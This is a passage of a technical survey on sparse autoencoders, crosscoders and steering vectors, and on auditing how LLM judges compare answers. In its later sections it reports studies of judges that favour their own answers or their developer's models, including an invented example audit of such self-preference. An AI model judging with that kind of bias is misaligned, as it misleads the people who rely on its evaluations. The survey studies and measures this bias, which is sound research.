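An exclusive latent is therefore weak evidence of a difference between two inputs unless it also appears under another penalty. *Delta-Crosscoder* uses BatchTopK because earlier work found that penalties on size can cause such shrinkage, and *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) uses it too. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) also designates some latents as shared and gives them only 10 to 20 percent of the usual penalty, so that they can represent common content.

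In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found another artifact. In many models, a few extremely large values make most of the variation in activations lie along one direction, which different training runs rebuild from different latents. In their crosscoders for four pairs of activation sets from Pythia-1.4B, only 3 to 4 percent of the 50 most important latents reappeared in a run with a different random start. Removing the direction from both inputs before training raised this to between 83 and 93 percent. In ordinary TopK SAEs for GPT-2, adding a sparsity penalty on the latents' strengths raised the corresponding share from 6 to 95 percent. Such pairs can also be studied with dictionaries trained directly on subtracted activations, but these have other problems.

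### Keeping the number of pairs down

A dictionary with n latents has n² possible pairs of a query latent and a key latent. For 16,384 latents, that is about 268 million pairs per head. There are far fewer than 268 million independent weights to learn, because a head compares positions using queries and keys with far fewer dimensions (64 in GPT-2 Small). The head's matrices and the dictionary's directions determine the interaction weight of every pair. Each method has a different way to avoid listing all the pairs, and each involves a tradeoff.

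| Method | How it limits the pairs | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive covariances | Looks for one named property at a time among the head's own dimensions | Relations nobody thought to name |
| Multitoken transcoders | Give each latent one mix of existing attention patterns | An explanation of those patterns |
| QK diagonalization | Pairs each query latent with one key latent | So far, an accurate copy of the patterns |
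| Complete replacement models | Rank the pairs that contribute most to a small head's attention | Comparisons spread over many weak pairs |
| Attention rules | Keep 100 key latents and 100 query latents for each of these, per output latent | Comparisons that need many rules |
| ACC++ | Combines each earlier component with each of the head's directions | Separate features within one component's output |
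| Crosscoders | Add the two inputs' scores without forming pairs | A general test for a match |

For a head in the tenth layer of GPT-2 Small, ACC++ starts with about 7,500 candidate signals on the query side (118 earlier components times 64 directions) and keeps only those needed to explain the attention.

PolySAE has the same growth problem within a single activation. In GPT-2 Small, a separate direction for every pair of its 16,384 latents would take more than 100 billion numbers. PolySAE instead computes 64 weighted sums of the latents, squares each one, and adds each square to the output along its own direction. Squaring a sum produces the products of its terms, since (z₁ + z₂)² = z₁² + 2z₁z₂ + z₂². Together with a similar step for triples, this adds only about 690,000 numbers to an SAE with 25 million, but all the pairs have to share the same 64 output directions.

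## What do dictionaries find in differences between activations or answers?

Subtracting one input's activation from another's combines information about both inputs without requiring a list of latent pairs. The difference is a vector of the same size as an activation, so a dictionary can decompose it into latents that might describe how the inputs differ. Some researchers apply an SAE trained on ordinary activations to a difference direction. Others train a new SAE on the differences, which works better but still mostly finds properties of single inputs.

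### Decomposing a steering vector

A steering vector is a difference direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behavior. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, studied one for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction. They used 340 multiple-choice questions, each with one answer that shows the behavior and one that doesn't. An instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B processed each question twice, with a different answer letter at the end each time. If a⁺ and a⁻ are the activations at the two letters, the steering vector is

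v = average of (a⁺ − a⁻)

over all the questions. The corrigible answer is sometimes A and sometimes B, at random, so the difference between the letters largely cancels out.

The average of the differences equals the difference between the averages, so pairing each corrigible answer with the other answer to an unrelated question would give exactly the same v. A steering vector describes how two groups of activations differ and contains no information about how the activations in any particular pair are related.

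Mayne and colleagues decomposed v with a public SAE for the same layer, and the most active latent had a strength of 95.04. When they gave the SAE a vector of zeros instead, the same latent was again the most active, at 89.06, and four of the top five latents were the same. The decomposition of v therefore mostly reflected the encoder's offsets.

The encoder has offsets because activations have components that barely depend on the text. Along the top latent's direction, ordinary activations are strongly negative on average, and the encoder adds about 86 to compensate. If the latent's dot product is −80 on a corrigible answer and −86 on the other answer, adding the offset gives raw scores of 6 and 0. If we subtract the activations first, the difference is 6, but the encoder still adds 86, so the latent appears to have a strength of 92. Steering vectors are also much shorter than activations,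 but stretching them doesn't help because they still lack the −86 that the offset is meant to cancel. Ten times the difference gives 60 + 86 = 146.

A separate problem is that the SAE can't return negative strengths. Of the latents active on either kind of answer, 51.2 percent were stronger on the answers without the behavior, so their strengths in v should be negative. The SAE can only return zero for them, which makes about half of the relevant latents look irrelevant. It can also activate the wrong latent. Mayne and colleagues found one latent that was active only on the answers without the behavior, and another that was rarely active on either kind. The cosine similarity between their directions was −0.82, so moving one unit against the first direction also means moving 0.82 units along the second, and the SAE therefore activated the second latent.

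### Encoding each side first

The remedy that Mayne and colleagues proposed is to encode the two activations separately and subtract the strengths afterward. If z and u are the strengths for a⁺ and a⁻, and e and f are the reconstruction errors, then

a⁺ − a⁻ = (z₁ − u₁)d₁ + … + (zₙ − uₙ)dₙ + (e − f)

The SAE now receives only the kind of activation it was trained on, the decoder's offset cancels, and each latent's contribution can be positive or negative. But the result contains two reconstruction errors instead of one. Suppose two activations have length 100 and differ by a vector of length 30. If the SAE makes an error of length 20 on each, and the two errors are unrelated, the combined error has a length of about 28, nearly as long as the difference we want to explain.

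Researchers now use this approach for steering. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) averages each latent's strength separately over texts that show a behavior and over neutral texts, takes the difference, and builds a steering direction from a few latents selective for the behavior.

Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *DSPA*, apply it to preferences between answers. Their data consist of about 61,000 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. For every latent, they calculate the share of an answer's tokens on which it is active, then subtract the rejected answer's share from the chosen one's. They average these differences separately for different kinds of prompt:

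Aᵢⱼ = average of gᵢ × (chosen share of latent j − rejected share of latent j)

Here gᵢ is 1 if latent i is active on unusually many of the prompt's tokens, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose people prefer numbered lists when they ask for instructions and dislike them when they ask for words of comfort. A latent for lists might have an average difference of zero over all prompts, but A would contain entries of opposite sign for the two kinds of prompt. Each entry multiplies something in the prompt by something in the answer, so A can represent whether an answer suits its prompt. The comparison between two answers to the same prompt is still separable, because each answer's shares can be scored without using the other answer.

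To steer a model, DSPA weakens the latents that A associates with rejected answers to similar prompts. On MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, this raised Gemma-2-2B's score from 3.91 to 4.39 and Gemma-2-9B's from 4.39 to 5.02. Editing one fixed set of latents for every prompt lowered both scores. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, DSPA slightly lowered Gemma-2-9B's score. The latents that DSPA edits were mostly features of discourse and style. Language models graded both benchmarks and may give certain styles higher scores, so better scores don't necessarily mean better content.

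Another way to handle negative differences is to let the latents be negative. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this with a cutoff on each side of zero. The AbsTopK SAEs of Zhu and colleagues also have signed latents. In steering tests, they did about as well as a difference between group averages, which needs labeled examples. On one layer of Qwen3-4B, steering raised a safety score from 17.0 to 81.3 with AbsTopK, 80.6 with the difference between averages and 78.2 with TopK.

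However, an AbsTopK encoder trained on ordinary activations is still fitted to inputs that contain the components subtraction removes, so it too should encode each activation separately before the subtraction. Allowing negative codes also does not always improve reconstruction, since AbsTopK's advantage did not carry over to the real activations in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*.

### Training a dictionary on differences

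An SAE trained on differences has no trouble with missing components, because all its training inputs lack them. Its task may also be easier, because a difference can involve fewer concepts than either input. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a "pretty pink round matte frame" and an "ugly grey round metallic frame". Each description involves five concepts, but subtraction removes the shape and the object, which they share, so the SAE only has to represent the three that differ.

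Joshi and colleagues use an encoder that is linear apart from an offset, so its latents can take either sign. Training minimizes the reconstruction error while limiting the average size of the latents. They proved that an idealized version, which instead limits the number of active latents, recovers exactly the concepts that vary, up to their order and scale. The proof requires activations to be linear in the concepts, the varying concepts to have linearly independent directions, and the pairs to be diverse enough.

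Diverse pairs can help a sparse dictionary separate features. Suppose only color and texture vary, and some pairs differ only in color. A dictionary with one latent for color and one for texture needs a single latent for those pairs. If we rotate both dictionary directions by 45 degrees, the reconstructions stay perfect, but those pairs now need two latents, so sparsity favors the original dictionary. If color and texture changed in every pair, both dictionaries would always need two latents, and sparsity would favor neither. Likewise, a dictionary trained on pairs of answers in which the longer one always has more bullet points may be unable to separate length from formatting.

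*From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of SAE on generated sentences with known tense, voice, sentiment and topic. That SAE was the best or close to the best of those compared, but supervised probes were generally much better. Across the SAEs, information about a concept was usually spread over several latents, and a probe needed about ten of them to reach its full accuracy. Changing the best latent for one concept often changed other concepts too.

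Difference-trained SAEs can also split a steering vector into parts. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) collected activations from two groups of texts, such as biomedical answers and general ones. They matched each activation from the first group with the most similar one from the second, subtracted the second from the first, and trained an SAE on the differences. The SAE had 16 latents, with four active on average. Non-negative latents work here because the order of subtraction never changes, so a positive strength always means "more biomedical".

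The latents the researchers kept for the biomedical texts included ones for cell signaling, medical treatment, research findings and disease. To measure consistency, they steered a model with each direction on 128 instructions, had a language model name the main concept that steering introduced, and calculated how similar these names were. The average similarity was 0.14 to 0.21 for the biomedical steering vectors, depending on the model and layer, and 0.33 to 0.46 for the latents. Part of this gain came from a filtering step that discarded unclear latents.

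Sparsity may matter less. Hiramatsu and colleagues also replaced the SAE with a singular value decomposition, which finds the directions that account for most of the differences and is not sparse. Its directions were on average more consistent than the SAE's in five of eight settings. However, only the SAE split the differences into finer concepts when the researchers allowed more directions.

In all these methods, a latent describes a property that one text has more of than the other. This can be a useful summary of a comparison, and has been most useful for studying preferences.

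### What distinguishes preferred answers

*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses a difference dictionary to find what people reward when they choose between two answers. It analyzes seven datasets of such choices, with a separate SAE for each.

The method turns both answers into vectors with text-embedding-3-small, a separate OpenAI model that represents a whole text as 1,536 numbers. The SAE takes the difference between the two vectors as input and has 32 latents, with four active on average. Either answer can come first, so a property can appear with either sign. ReLU SAEs therefore learned redundant pairs of latents, such as one for "more emojis in the first answer" and one for "more emojis in the second". Movva and colleagues removed the ReLU so that one signed latent could represent both.

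Next, a language model writes a description of each latent from five pairs on which that latent has high strength. Another language model reads 300 new pairs and marks which answer fits the description better, if either does. The description passes if these marks correlate with the latent's strength by more than chance. On average, descriptions passed for 19.6 of the 32 latents. Only 4.9 passed when the SAE was replaced with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variation.

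This threshold is fairly low. With 300 pairs and a correction for testing 32 latents, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough. The average correlation was 0.33, so a typical description accounted for only about 11 percent of the variation in its latent's strength. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable because the marks have only three possible values. Even so, a label such as "uses informal language" describes its latent only approximately.

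The last step estimates how each latent relates to people's choices. A logistic regression predicts the chance that people prefer the first answer:

P(first preferred) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the latent's strength, ℓ is the difference in length, and σ turns any number into a probability. Including ℓ prevents a latent from looking important just because it tracks length.

The results differed widely between datasets. On LMArena, where users vote between chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's predicted win rate by 31 percentage points, while headings, lists and bold text raised it by 19. In HH-RLHF, the dataset that Kirin used, complying with violent or illegal requests lowered the predicted win rate by 14 points. Reddit users liked informal language.

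The refusal latent also identified examples that affected training. A reward model trained on the LMArena votes chose the safe answer on only 8.9 percent of a benchmark's safety questions, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. When Movva and colleagues reversed the votes on the 1,000 pairs where this latent was strongest and retrained the model, its safety score rose to 46.2 percent and its other scores hardly changed.

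Such a latent can miss how an answer relates to its prompt. In the Community Alignment dataset, emphasizing environmental sustainability lowered an answer's win rate by 34 points. Most of the annotators described themselves as politically left or center, so indifference to the environment probably doesn't explain the drop. When the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to what the user had asked, and the annotators were apparently responding to that. The SAE received only the answers, so it couldn't represent whether the topic was relevant to the prompt.

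A logistic regression on all 32 latents predicted people's choices with an average AUROC of 0.672. A reward model that Movva and colleagues fine-tuned on the same data reached 0.766. The gap was small on LMArena (0.700 against 0.716) and large on HH-RLHF (0.587 against 0.789).

Compressing the embedding difference to 32 SAE latents accounts for only 0.06 of the 0.20 gap on HH-RLHF. A regression on the full difference scored 0.647, and adding products of prompt and answer embeddings raised the score to 0.674. The reward model takes the text itself as input, so it can use details that the embeddings omit. But reward models usually score each answer separately too, so the gap is not evidence that people's preferences require a non-separable comparison.

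### The same method on three judges

*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) applies this method to language models that act as judges. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash chose between answers in 27,734 pairs from three of the same datasets. The paper compares several ways of finding 32 features that describe the pairs, then uses each set of features to predict the judges' choices.

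| How the features were found | Interpretable features, of 32 | AUROC across the three judges |
|---|---|---|
| PCA on answer differences | 4 | 0.63–0.67 |
| SAE on answer differences | 18 | 0.61–0.66 |
| Larger SAE, with 32 latents selected using the judges' choices | 7–17 | 0.63–0.67 |
| PCA on a supervised network | 0–4 | 0.81–0.84 |
| SAE on a supervised network | 4–6 | 0.81–0.84 |

The SAE on differences found by far the most features that a short description could explain, and its accuracy was almost as high as PCA's. Its latents also suggest ways that judges differ from people. All three judges favored answers that emphasized concrete structures and measurable steps over flexibility, while people tended to favor flexibility. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was less favorable than people toward answers that directly fulfilled a potentially sensitive request. GPT-5.1 chose answers from OpenAI's models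 12 percentage points more often than people did. In about a quarter of the cases where only GPT-5.1 preferred the OpenAI answer, a latent for fulfilling or refusing harmful requests was active, so some of its apparent preference for OpenAI's models may be a preference about safety.

Another result, on questions from Reddit about law and academic life, needs checking before anyone relies on it. GPT-5.1 agreed with Reddit users on these questions only about 30 percent of the time. Random choices would agree half the time, so either GPT-5.1 systematically picked the less popular answer or the labels of one side were reversed during processing. A reversal would turn the usual 70 percent agreement into 30 percent.

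### What does the gap show?

Supervised features predict the judges' choices much better than the SAE's latents do. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith conclude that the relation between embedding differences and judgments is substantially nonlinear. The supervised network had several advantages over the SAE, but comparing the answers was not one of them, so its better predictions don't show that judges compare answers in a way that no difference dictionary could capture.

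For each answer, the network receives the prompt's embedding p, the answer's embedding r, the products of their matching entries, and the absolute differences |p − r|. It passes these through a small nonlinear network that ends in a single score. The preference is then

s(p, second answer) − s(p, first answer)

The network scores each answer separately, so its comparison is as separable as a linear probe's. Its higher AUROC shows that separate scores can predict these judges' choices far better than the SAE's latents do. It doesn't show that the choices are non-separable, or even that they depend nonlinearly on the embedding difference, because the network doesn't receive that difference.

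The prompt could explain part of the gap, since the products and absolute differences let the network measure how well an answer fits the question. The labels could explain another part, since the SAE learns whatever helps reconstruct the differences between answers, most of which a judge may ignore. The network is trained on the judges' choices, so it can use all 32 of its features for what matters to those choices.

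The evaluation may also favor the supervised network. The paper describes a random 80/20 split for training the network and a random 80/20 split for testing how well its features predict the judges. If the two splits were drawn separately, about 80 percent of the test pairs were in the network's training data.

Training a series of models, each with one more advantage than the last, would separate these explanations. The first would be a linear model trained on the judges' choices and given the whole embedding difference. The second would also get the prompt, and the third could also score each answer nonlinearly. Only the fourth, which would read both answers together, would test for a non-separable comparison. Kirin's version of this last step, on human preferences, gained at most a point or so.

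Movva and colleagues report results for some of the earlier steps, using people's choices. On average over five datasets, replacing the latents with the full embedding difference raised the AUROC from 0.672 to about 0.70, and adding the prompt, even with its interactions, raised it by less than 0.01. If judges resembled people in this respect, nonlinear scoring would have to explain most of the judges' gap. But judges may use the prompt more consistently than people do, so this needs a direct test.

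No score based on content can explain all of a judge's behavior. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the second answer 61 percent of the time, even though the order of the answers was random. An answer's embedding is the same wherever the answer appears in the judge's prompt, so none of the 32 latents can represent this bias.

### Whose differences are they?

The dictionaries in both preference studies use embeddings from a separate model rather than the judge's activations, which don't exist for the human datasets. A formatting latent that predicts a judge's choices shows that formatting correlates with the verdict, but the judge might be responding to something that well-formatted answers tend to share, such as thoroughness. Changing only an answer's formatting and asking the judge again would test this. Finding out whether the judge itself represents the difference requires examining its internals.

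Both studies also removed questions with an objectively correct answer, because embeddings are unlikely to encode correctness. The data would therefore not have included a choice between "Canberra" and "Sydney" as the capital of Australia. Unsurprisingly, the remaining latents mostly describe tone, format, topic and willingness to help. DSPA, whose SAEs take a language model's activations as input rather than embeddings, also found mostly style. But it counts how often latents are active over a whole answer, which would tend to hide a single wrong word.

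The encoder is also limited because, like a linear probe on differences, it only subtracts one answer's score from the other's. The result is zero whether both answers refuse a request or both comply, so the latent can't be used to distinguish these cases.

Because the cutoff that makes the latents sparse comes after the subtraction, an analyst who reads two opposite latents together can detect when two answers match along a direction, which a plain probe can't do. With ReLU and no offsets, a pair of latents with encoder directions e and −e has a total strength of |e·a − e·b|, where a and b are the embeddings of the two answers. This total is zero when e·a and e·b are equal, whatever their value.

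With signed latents, the cutoff can even produce circular preferences. Suppose a latent counts only if its value is at least 1 in size, and three answers have these scores:

| Answer | Score for latent 1 | Score for latent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2.4 |
| B | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| C | 1.8 | 0 |

A regression gives latent 1 a weight of 2 and latent 2 a weight of 1. A and B differ by 0.9 on latent 1, which is too small to count, so A beats B by 1.2 on latent 2. B beats C by 1.2 in the same way. A and C differ by 1.8 on latent 1, which is large enough to count. C gains 2 × 1.8 = 3.6 from that difference and loses only 2.4 on latent 2, so C beats A by 1.2.

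Without the cutoff, each answer would have a fixed total and no cycle could arise. The cycle comes from the analyst's dictionary, so a judge that ranked all three answers consistently could still appear to have circular preferences. Anyone who finds such a cycle should check it against the judge's choices between the same three answers, with each pair shown in both orders.

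## How can a model's comparative judgments be audited?

Developers automate comparisons between answers in two main ways. A reward model scores each answer in a separate run, and the answer with the higher score wins. A pairwise judge is a language model that reads both answers in one prompt and picks one. A dictionary of single activations can in principle explain a reward model's choices, but a pairwise judge can also compare the answers through attention.

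### Reward models and pairwise judges

A reward model's comparisons are separable by construction, however complicated its network is. Any bias it has must appear in the score of a single answer. In the simplest design, that score is a weighted sum of latent strengths. If the latents have strengths zᵢ on one answer and uᵢ on the other, the margin between the answers is

w₁(z₁ − u₁) + … + wₙ(zₙ − uₙ)

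Suppose a latent for clear explanations has a weight of 0.5 and strengths of 4 on the first answer and 1 on the second, and a latent for factual errors has a weight of −1 and strengths of 0 and 2. The first latent contributes 1.5 to the margin and the second contributes 2. If no other latents are active, these contributions account for the first answer's entire margin of 3.5. In a reward model that wasn't built on latents, the SAE's errors on the two answers add another term to the margin.

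Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) built a reward model, *SparseRM*, from SAE latents. They ran a language model on a question and one answer and took the activation at the last token. They compared how often each latent was active on preferred and on rejected answers, and kept the 128 latents with the largest difference in each direction. A small network takes the dot products of the activation with these 256 latents' directions and returns one score. With about 1,000 labeled examples, SparseRM was the most accurate of five reward models on a truthfulness dataset and beat most of the others on two safety datasets.

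Single answers therefore contain much of what these preferences depend on. But SparseRM is harder to interpret than the weighted sum above. A dot product with a latent's direction can be large even when the latent is off, because other directions overlap with it. The latent's label therefore only loosely describes what the dot product measures. The small network is also nonlinear, so its output is not a sum of 256 separate contributions.

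A pairwise judge is less restricted, because its verdict can depend on any relation between the responses. *TrustJudge* (2025) includes a typical prompt, which instructs the judge to compare two responses, explain its choice briefly, and answer A or B, or C for a tie. The prompt also instructs the judge to ignore the order and length of the responses.

The prompt format doesn't determine how the judge compares the answers. The judge could still score each answer separately and subtract one score from the other, much as the multiple-choice heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku attend to whichever option already has an active "correct answer" latent.

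In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025) found that language models were more biased toward long answers and an authoritative tone when they compared two answers than when they assessed each one alone. Their remedy, PRePair, has the model reason about each answer separately before comparing them. It improved results on LLMBar, a benchmark that includes answers that look good but fail to follow the instructions.

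A stronger bias in pairwise judging doesn't show that the comparison is non-separable. Suppose a judge's score is quality + 0.1 × length when it sees one answer and quality + 0.3 × length when it sees two. The pairwise prompt triples the length bias, but the comparison is still separable because the judge scores each answer on its own and subtracts one score from the other.

### What happens inside a judge that rates one text

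Most studies of judges' internals use judges that rate a single text. Some of these judges still have to compare two things, such as a summary and its source article.

Vasava and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, studied this case in two 32-layer judges, Themis and Prometheus. GPT-4o inserted one error into a news summary, such as a changed name, a wrong number or a misspelling, and the judge rated both versions from 1 to 5. The researchers then copied activations from the run with the correct summary into the run with the error and measured how much this restored the correct summary's rating.

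In both judges, MLPs in the first few layers registered the error at the altered token. When the error was a changed name or number, attention in the middle layers also mattered mainly at that token. Vasava and Jiang interpret this as the judge retrieving the right detail from the article. When the error was a wrong preposition, the effect spread to the next two or three tokens. In Themis, attention in layers 13 to 15 then carried the result to the last position, where later MLPs built up the rating. The rating became readable at layer 26 in Themis and layer 25 in Prometheus.

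These results show where the computation happens, but not what the heads compared. To test whether a head compares "Paris" in the summary with "London" in the article, one could change "London" to "Paris" in the article and leave the summary as it is. The head's output at the summary's "Paris" should change if it depends on whether the two words match. The study also covers only errors that changed the rating, so it doesn't explain how judges miss errors.

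Even if the judge matches each name against the article, its choice between two summaries could still be separable. Each match depends on both a summary and the article, but the matching yields one rating per summary, and the judge could choose by subtracting one rating from the other.

A model's verdict can also depend on the format of the answer. In an example from *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026), Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two sentences at 3 out of 5 but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. The researchers traced connections between heads and MLPs in five models on five tasks, including sentence similarity and the helpfulness of a single response. In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the difference between a high and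 a low rating.

Some components were important in both formats, and others in only one. To test the shared components, Feldhus and colleagues copied their activations from a prompt that deserved the top rating into a yes-or-no prompt that deserved a "No". In Qwen2.5-7B, this changed the answer to "Yes" at least 99 percent of the time on three tasks with more than a handful of test pairs. In Gemma-3-27B, it worked 96.8 percent of the time for sentence similarity but 0.7 percent of the time for judging whether one sentence follows from another. A judge may therefore compute a similar judgment for both formats but lose it before the output in one of them, though the evidence varies widely between models.

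Their method also doesn't explain which features made a head attend from one position to another, which matters for comparisons. It measures the connection between two positions by multiplying what the head copies by how much it attends. Attribution graphs with fixed attention patterns have the same limitation.

Many biases don't involve a comparison. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant cues to answers that judges scored one at a time from 1 to 10. Notes saying that most reviewers had found an answer unhelpful lowered Llama-3.1-8B's scores by an average of 1.56 points. Labeling the answer with a weaker model's name, as in "GPT-2:", lowered them by 0.38.

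For each type of cue, the researchers computed a direction from the difference between activations with and without the cue. Adding this direction to the activations for an unaltered answer reproduced the unfair score, and subtracting it from the activations for an answer with the cue brought the score close to the original. Random directions of the same length had at most a tenth of the effect. Projections onto the cue directions also predicted when a judge would lower its score, with an AUROC of 0.82 on three benchmarks not used for training, compared with 0.63 for a language model that read only the text.

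Each of these cues is a property of one answer, so a single activation can represent it and an SAE might find it. The study's seven biases did not include self-preference, a judge's tendency to favor its own answers. Self-preference might depend on one answer's style or on how the two answers relate.

### What a pairwise judge's activations contain

*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) studied judges that read both answers in the same prompt, using the part of LLMBar in which the worse answer looks better on the surface. Even when averaged over both answer orders, the verdicts of 50 judges matched human labels a mean of only 45.6 percent of the time. Probes trained on the same judges' activations matched the labels 84.6 percent of the time.

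Much of this gap comes from length. On this benchmark, the shorter answer is right about 80 percent of the time, and a probe can learn to choose it. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probes still reached 68.6 percent, compared with 50.7 percent for probes trained on shuffled labels. On HH-RLHF, where length hardly predicts the label, the probes did slightly worse than the averaged verdicts.

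The activations therefore contain information about quality that the verdicts don't reflect. But the judge may not have computed which answer was better. Attention may have brought separate information about each answer to the last position, where the probe combined it into a comparison. Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish three claims: that a probe can decode the preference, that changing the activations changes the verdict, and that the judge used the information the probe decodes. They provide evidence for the first two and leave the third open.

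Their evidence for the second claim comes from interventions on 41 judges. Patching the activation began to reverse the verdict at a median depth of 58 percent of the layers, but the verdict could be read directly only at about 91 percent. Switching off a small set of attention heads reduced position bias by 33 to 54 percent, compared with about 3 percent for random heads. This shows that these heads contribute to position bias, but not which features they compare.

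Direct attribution is a common shortcut that ranks components by what they add directly to the verdict, but the study found it unreliable. Its rankings had a correlation of only 0.31 with the effects of removing the components, because 82 percent of the biased effect passed through other components first. An early head that compares two answers could therefore rank low even if the verdict depends on it.

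Another approach takes the difference between activations for two contrasting prompts. In *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025), linear probes on such differences consistently made better comparisons than the models' own calibrated verdicts, even when trained without labels. The difference can reflect a comparison the model has made if each prompt contains both answers and the prompts differ only in the verdict they state, but not if each prompt contains only one answer.

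### Steering against self-preference

Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, tried to remove self-preference from a pairwise judge. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct chose between its own summaries of 1,000 news articles and summaries by GPT-3.5. Three models from other families voted on which summary was better, and the researchers dropped pairs where the order of the summaries changed the choice.

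When Llama chose its own summary, the choice counted as justified if the majority of the other models agreed and unjustified if they didn't. In a third group, Llama and the majority both chose GPT-3.5's summary. An ideal correction would reverse every unjustified choice and leave the other choices unchanged.

The researchers made one kind of steering vector by subtracting average activations for biased choices from those for unbiased ones. They made another by directly optimizing a vector to change the choice. They also tried adding a reminder about self-preference to the prompt, and fine-tuning the model. The table shows the share of choices that each method reversed.

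| Method | Unjustified self-choices | Justified self-choices | Correct choices of GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference, authors hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Average difference, authors shown | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Optimized vector, authors hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Optimized vector, authors shown | 23% | 78% | 83% |
| Reminder in the prompt | 0% | 100% | 88% |
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% |

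With the average-difference vectors, Llama chose GPT-3.5's summary most of the time, whichever summary was better. It did so in 97 percent of the first group, 87 to 93 percent of the second and 77 to 80 percent of the third. The 97 percent is therefore not evidence of a near-perfect correction.

Barzdukas and colleagues suggest that self-preference involves several directions or a nonlinear representation. The vector may also have captured the verdict more than the bias. In all the biased examples, Llama chose its own summary. If it mostly chose GPT-3.5's in the unbiased ones, subtracting the averages would largely give a direction for "choose the other summary". Including equal numbers of both choices in each group would remove this confound, but would require adding cases where Llama wrongly chose GPT-3.5's summary.

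### Starting an audit with behavior

An audit should start with behavioral tests, which are cheap and work on any judge, and use their results to decide what to look for inside the model. The following example has a judge called J that may favor its own answers. **All numbers about J are invented.**

J and other models have answered 1,000 questions, and each of J's answers is paired with one from another model. Human reviewers, who aren't told which model wrote which answer, prefer J's answer in exactly half of the pairs. J then judges the same pairs, also without being told.

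One way to check for position bias is to have J judge every pair of answers in both orders. J chooses its own answer 70 percent of the time when that answer comes first and 54 percent when it comes second. The average is 62 percent, 12 points above the reviewers' rate. J is biased toward the first position, but that can't explain the 12 points, because each answer comes first equally often.

Each order of the two answers needs several runs, since a judge can change its verdict by chance. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) treats consistency across runs as separate from a judge's pairwise verdicts and its scores for single answers. Averaging the two orders is also better than discarding pairs where they disagree. Suppose J chooses its own answer in both orders on 500 pairs and the other answer in both orders on 260. Discarding the remaining 240 would raise its self-choice rate from 62 to 66 percent,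 because the discarded pairs tend to be the close ones.

Swapping the order can also expose a second bias. In Mukherjee and Sitaram's study, averaging over both orders lowered accuracy from 48.3 to 45.6 percent, because position bias had partly hidden the judges' preference for long answers. J's own answers might be longer, so the auditor repeats the test on pairs of similar length and still finds a rate of 61 percent.

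At this point the auditor can say that J chooses its own answers more often than the reviewers choose them, and that order and length don't explain the difference. This doesn't show that J recognizes its own writing, because J may be responding to some other feature of its answers that the reviewers don't value.

**An audit can compare pairwise verdicts with separate scores.** J now scores each answer from 1 to 10 in a separate prompt. J's own answer gets the higher score in 52 percent of pairs, counting ties as half. This means 10 of the 12 points appear only when both answers are in the same prompt. An audit of the separate scores alone would have missed most of the problem.

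The change of format might cause the bias, as in the sentence-similarity example of Feldhus and colleagues. To check, the auditor can keep the pairwise prompt and compare each answer with the same reference answer. If J's own answers still gain about 12 points, the pairwise format is enough to explain the bias. Otherwise, the bias depends on which answer J's is compared with.

A test that only partly separates the answers is harder to interpret. In one procedure from *Evidence Lock Before Commitment* (2026), a judge assesses each answer in a separate call, and a third call chooses a winner from the two written assessments. The third call can still compare the assessments in a non-separable way. It also can't recover anything the assessments left out, so a changed verdict may reflect lost information rather than reduced bias.

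### Do the judge's scores add up?

Evaluators often summarize a judge's verdicts with a Bradley–Terry model, as *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) notes. This model gives each answer one score and sets the log-odds of choosing one answer over another equal to the difference between their scores, so it assumes the judge is separable. A ranking built this way can't show that J treats its own answer differently depending on the rival, because the model averages those differences into one score.

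To test the assumption, let m(x, y) be the log-odds that J chooses x over y, averaged over both orders. If each answer has its own score, then for any three answers A, C and D

m(A, D) = m(A, C) + m(C, D)

A judge can pass this test and still be biased. If J adds a fixed bonus of 1 to its own answer A, then m(A, C) and m(A, D) both rise by 1 and the equation still holds. Passing shows only that a separate score for each answer can describe the verdicts, including any bias.

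The choice of answers determines which relations the test can detect. The auditor suspects that J defends its own answer against disagreement, and collects three answers to each of 300 new questions:

- A is J's own answer.
- C is another model's answer with the same conclusion as A.
- D is another model's answer with a different conclusion.

The average margins are 0.2 for A over C, 0.1 for C over D and 1.4 for A over D. If J scored A, C and D separately, the margin for A over D would be 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, which corresponds to J choosing A about 57 percent of the time. A margin of 1.4 corresponds to about 80 percent.

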